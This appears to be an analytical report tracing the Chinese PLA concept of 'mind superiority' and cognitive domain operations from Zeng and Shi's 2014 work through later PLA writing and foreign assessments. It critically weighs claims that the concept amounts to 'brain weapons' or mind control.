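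Zeng's broader theme, that a foreign power can bring down a government by changing what its people believe, was even older. According to Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Chinese researchers developed the idea of "strategic psychological warfare" in the 1990s to explain the Soviet collapse and the Gulf War. The Academy of Military Science included it in the 2001 edition of its *Science of Military Strategy*. According to that textbook, modern psychological warfare targets a hostile nation's whole population, goes on in peacetime, and works through daily news, cultural events, academic exchanges and personal contacts. The textbook also accused Western countries of using the internet to promote their values. Zeng and Shi's complaints about Hollywood and the Fulbright programme, 13 years later, largely repeated these arguments.

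Zeng and Shi mostly synthesized and popularized existing ideas. They combined the PLA's old fear of subversion with the newer American vocabulary, and gave the contest a goal that any officer could compare with command of the air. Their four methods and their examples from films and the news made the theory easy to repeat. Beauchamp-Mustafaga calls their work the first popular theoretical research on the cognitive domain in the PLA.

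### Chinese authors after 2014

Others soon adopted the term "mind superiority". According to Tsuchiya, the April 2014 *PLA Daily* article that warned soldiers about WeChat predicted that new media would take mind superiority away from China. In April 2015, Lan Zhouda and Ma Jianguang published an article in *National Defense Technology*, an NUDT journal, on the "colour revolutions" as a new type of cyber warfare seen "from the perspective of mind superiority". Kania's notes show that Shi and Zeng had published on cognitive security in the same journal the year before. A month after Lan and Ma's article, Li Donghang wrote in *PLA Daily* that China was already in a war for mind superiority.

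All three articles belong to the defensive phase of 2013–2016. In the next phase, PLA authors began to discuss influencing other countries' populations in peacetime. Beauchamp-Mustafaga cites a December 2016 article in *China Military Science* as an early example.

By 2018, computer engineers at Base 311, the PLA's leading psychological warfare unit, were writing about the equipment they would need for operations on Facebook, Twitter and the messaging app LINE, and complaining that the PLA had done little research on it. Beauchamp-Mustafaga thinks the base was probably responsible for disinformation before Taiwan's local elections that November. The evidence is fairly weak, since it includes claims by anonymous Taiwanese officials. Other researchers suspected party departments or private contractors.

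Even if Base 311 was responsible, Zeng's theory may not have guided the operation. Promoting a candidate on social media for a few months is a much smaller task than changing a nation's values over decades. The most practical PLA guidance Beauchamp-Mustafaga found was a graduate student's 2017 article on how to imitate Taiwanese phrasing on PTT, a popular bulletin board, so that readers wouldn't notice that the author was from the mainland. Writers could follow that advice without a theory of cognitive space.

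It is also unclear how many PLA authors cite Zeng and how many only use the same words. Beauchamp-Mustafaga lists researchers from Base 311, NUDT and three other PLA institutions who had "cited" the work, but he could mean either Zeng and Shi's research or the general concept of cognitive domain operations.

The clearest resemblance to Zeng's ideas is in a 2018 article by six NUDT researchers, who called these operations "the main battlefield for other countries conducting ideological penetration". But the article then discusses six technologies for measuring, disrupting or strengthening cognition and for handling subliminal messages, which are much closer to laboratory psychology than anything in Zeng's 2014 interviews. One of the researchers, Lei Xiao, has the same name as a co-author of Zhu Xueling's 2013 article on emotional faces.

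Guo Yunfei's *PLA Daily* article of June 2020 has *zhinaoquan* in its headline but never names Zeng in the translation by Chinascope. Newspaper articles seldom have footnotes, so Guo may still have read him. The content is very different, however. Guo divides the military use of brain science into four parts:

- reading information from the brain;
- imitating it in computer chips;
- controlling it with electrical or magnetic stimulation;
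- strengthening it through training and stimulation.

Beauchamp-Mustafaga notes that Zeng focused on whole societies and their ideology, while Guo wrote about technologies for use on individuals and left out ideology. Guo was president of the PLA's Information Engineering University, which then belonged to the Strategic Support Force, the branch responsible for cyber and psychological operations. Beauchamp-Mustafaga therefore treats Guo's version as the dominant one, at least in that branch. If he is right, Zeng's term had been adopted more widely than his theory by 2020.

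### What foreign analysts made of the theory

Tsuchiya's 2015 article is the earliest and harshest detailed foreign assessment found. He considered mind superiority close to "brainwashing" and a form of "unrestricted warfare". Two PLA officers had published that theory in 1999, arguing that war could be fought with finance, trade, media and law as well as weapons. Tsuchiya thought Zeng and Shi's theory was distinctive because it blamed all of China's problems on the West, above all on American ideas. He added that China might use its own culture against others in the same way.

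The charge of blaming the West fits what Zeng and Shi said about academic exchanges, but "all" is an overstatement. They blamed Chinese producers for the television dramas that trivialized the war with Japan, and they thought Chinese culture needed to become more creative.

Tsuchiya also wrote that the United States had started with technology, and that its defence research agency, DARPA, was funding brain research. China, he wrote, had a concept, but its technology was still catching up. He expected China to combine the concept with its own brain research before long.

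Writing about the term "mind superiority" in 2020, Kania said that Zeng and Shi's book "coined this term most prominently", which is more accurate than saying they invented it. She found no official or doctrinal definition of the term and thought it unlikely to be part of PLA doctrine at the time. She explained that a prominent PLA researcher often proposes a concept, others debate it and change its meaning, and official planners may eventually adopt it. By her account, mind superiority had reached the debate stage.

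In his 2023 report for RAND, Beauchamp-Mustafaga still called Zeng a leading theorist but now treated his view as one of several. He found that PLA authors broadly agreed on the purpose of psychological warfare but disagreed about how to conduct it. He could not tell whether the most ambitious of them represented mainstream opinion or were "outliers competing for resources". His doubt is sensible, because a military researcher who predicts that future wars will depend on his own specialty has an obvious interest in saying so.

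He expected most of the technologies he studied to make little difference to China's behaviour. He worried more that leaders in Beijing might put too much faith in them, believe they could predict or steer an opponent's decisions, and miscalculate in a crisis. Zeng's theory could lead them to miscalculate in the same way, even if it is wrong, but none of the sources found shows a senior Chinese leader endorsing it.

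### Artificial intelligence and the engineers at NUDT

Other PLA authors connected mind superiority with brain science and AI. In October 2016, a year before Zhu and Zeng's article on brain science, a *PLA Daily* article cited by Kania presented China's planned national brain project as opening a new contest for mind superiority. In March 2018, Shen Shoulin and Zhang Guoning wrote in the same newspaper about "intelligence dominance" (制智权), an advantage in the quality and speed of human or artificial thinking. Kania says that in recent writings, PLA authors treat intelligence dominance and mind superiority as related ideas, or sometimes as the same idea.

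The argument is that AI will make war faster and more complicated, and that as machines do more of the fighting, the remaining human decisions will matter more and an enemy will try harder to disrupt them. Wu Mingxi, a researcher at a Chinese weapons institute, went further in a 2020 book on intelligentized warfare, describing all conflict in the era of such warfare as cognitive conflict. This focus on decisions returns the discussion to the commander's mind and away from Zeng's main interest, the general public.

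Another use of AI is closer to Zeng's interests. In a June 2019 article, authors including staff of Base 311 proposed that software, instead of people, run false online accounts, writing the posts and choosing when to publish them. Language models have since made such posts easy to write, but changing readers' minds is still difficult.

NUDT's engineering research on brain-computer interfaces is separate from Zeng's work. Kania reports that the university's cognitive science team, led by Hu Dewen, had worked on the interfaces for more than 20 years. The team's system processes electrical signals from the brain to let a person operate a robot, vehicle or computer.

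NUDT is an important centre for this research in China but not the largest. *Bibliometric Analysis of China’s Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2024) selected 663 Chinese papers relevant to enhancing human cognition. NUDT researchers were first authors of 24, which put the university tenth. Tianjin University came first with 95. The study excluded military applications, so its figures are weak evidence of how much military work NUDT does.

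### How a theory turns into a "brain weapon"

Some foreign writers present this literature as evidence of weapons. The Washington Times (2025) said that many PLA researchers were working on warfare aimed at the human brain, with the goal of world domination, and cited specialists who said China had embraced weapons designed to affect the mind. *Taiwan’s Multidomain Cognitive War*, an article on a US Marine Corps University site, opens with a quotation about the coming "battle for brain control" and lists "NeuroStrike" and "mind control" among its keywords.

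The quotation comes from Guo's article and matches Chinascope's translation word for word. *Taiwan's Multidomain Cognitive War* credits it to *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, which had only republished the article from *PLA Daily*. This attribution makes one university president's newspaper article, with "mind superiority" translated as "brain control", look like a statement by the party. Guo also wrote that the theory was still exploratory, with many obstacles between the laboratory and the battlefield, and called for stronger ethical rules on brain research.

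Beauchamp-Mustafaga was less careful in 2019 than he became later. He mentioned lasers pointed at American pilots near the PLA's base in Djibouti and unexplained illnesses among US consulate staff in Guangzhou as signs that China might already be using "cognitive interference" weapons. But a laser that dazzles a pilot attacks the eyes rather than cognition, and he acknowledged that nobody had officially blamed any country for the illnesses. In his 2023 report he found strong evidence that the PLA had used laser weapons but said it was unclear whether the PLA intended them as psychological warfare.

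*Cognitive Warfare*, a report by the private intelligence firm Grey Dynamics, predicts that China will have advanced cognitive warfare capabilities within the decade. But the firm found no public information that China was fielding working brain-computer interfaces for military use. Secret programmes may exist, but Zeng's articles are not evidence that they do.

### Official texts and recent writing

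Cognitive domain operations have gained official recognition more slowly than one might expect from the number of articles about them. In its 2020 *Science of Military Strategy*, China's National Defense University listed the cognitive domain alongside land, sea, air, space and other domains in which forces must work together. Beauchamp-Mustafaga took this as a sign of growing acceptance, but he found no authoritative text that formally defined cognitive domain operations or explained how they relate to the "three warfares". Research for this report found no later text that does either.

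The Pentagon takes the idea seriously enough to cover cognitive domain operations in its 2024 annual report on China, according to Defense One's *Pentagon’s annual China-power report notes nuclear, influence threats—but also corruption* (2024). Class FM's *China counting on cyber-psychological cocktail to expand dominance*, which appears to cover the same edition, describes these operations as a mix of psychological warfare and cyber operations aimed at everyone from ordinary citizens to senior officials. That range of targets resembles Zeng's. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) concentrated on China's progress in generative AI.

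Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024) testified to a US congressional commission about an influence strategy that had grown out of the three warfares and was changing to include new technology. This makes Zeng one contributor to its long development.

*How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan* (Takagi 2026) is the best recent check on the grander claims. Takagi read *PLA Daily* essays on military theory from 2023 and 2024 and found that those on AI were mostly about practical matters, such as helping commanders understand a battlefield and make decisions. Essayists who discussed cognitive domain operations mainly meant mass persuasion. He concluded that plans to intimidate or directly manipulate an enemy's leaders were still largely theoretical, and that foreigners often mistake the whole effort for "mind control". Mass persuasion is closer to Zeng's 2014 theory than to Guo's brain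 technologies, though Takagi's findings don't show that the essayists got the idea from Zeng.

Foreign writers still quote Zeng, but they rely on very few translations. HSToday's *Cognitive Domain Operations and the Limits of ‘Mind Superiority’*, an undated essay that discusses Taiwanese figures for 2025, repeats the 2017 definition of cognitive space in the same English wording that Beauchamp-Mustafaga used in 2019. The essay treats mind superiority as settled PLA doctrine, which the evidence doesn't support, but its main objection to the idea is a good one. Someone who understands an opponent's assumptions can exploit them, as when a general in a famous Chinese novel leaves his city gates open and the enemy, suspecting a trap, withdraws. This is not command of the opponent's mind, because he still makes his own decision and may decide differently next time.

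Other writers now use Chinese sources other than Zeng. *All in the Mind*, in the Indian defence magazine FORCE, takes its definition of cognitive domain operations from another *PLA Daily* article. Landoni quotes He Fuchu, a general and military scientist who predicted in 2017 that the human brain would become "a new combat space". An American military article on cognitive warfare, summarized in Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare* (2025), opens with the same prediction. Writers on brain science prefer He Fuchu, probably because he held a senior post at the Academy of Military Science and spoke directly about the brain.

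American authors have begun to make a similar case for their own side. Giordano and Schmidle (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare and the Brain-as-Battlespace*, urge the Pentagon to set up a centre for "cognitive security" and fund ten years of research, partly because of what China and other rivals are doing. They concede that most cognitive warfare today works indirectly, through media and social networks. They do not mention Zeng, though these were his main subjects in 2014.
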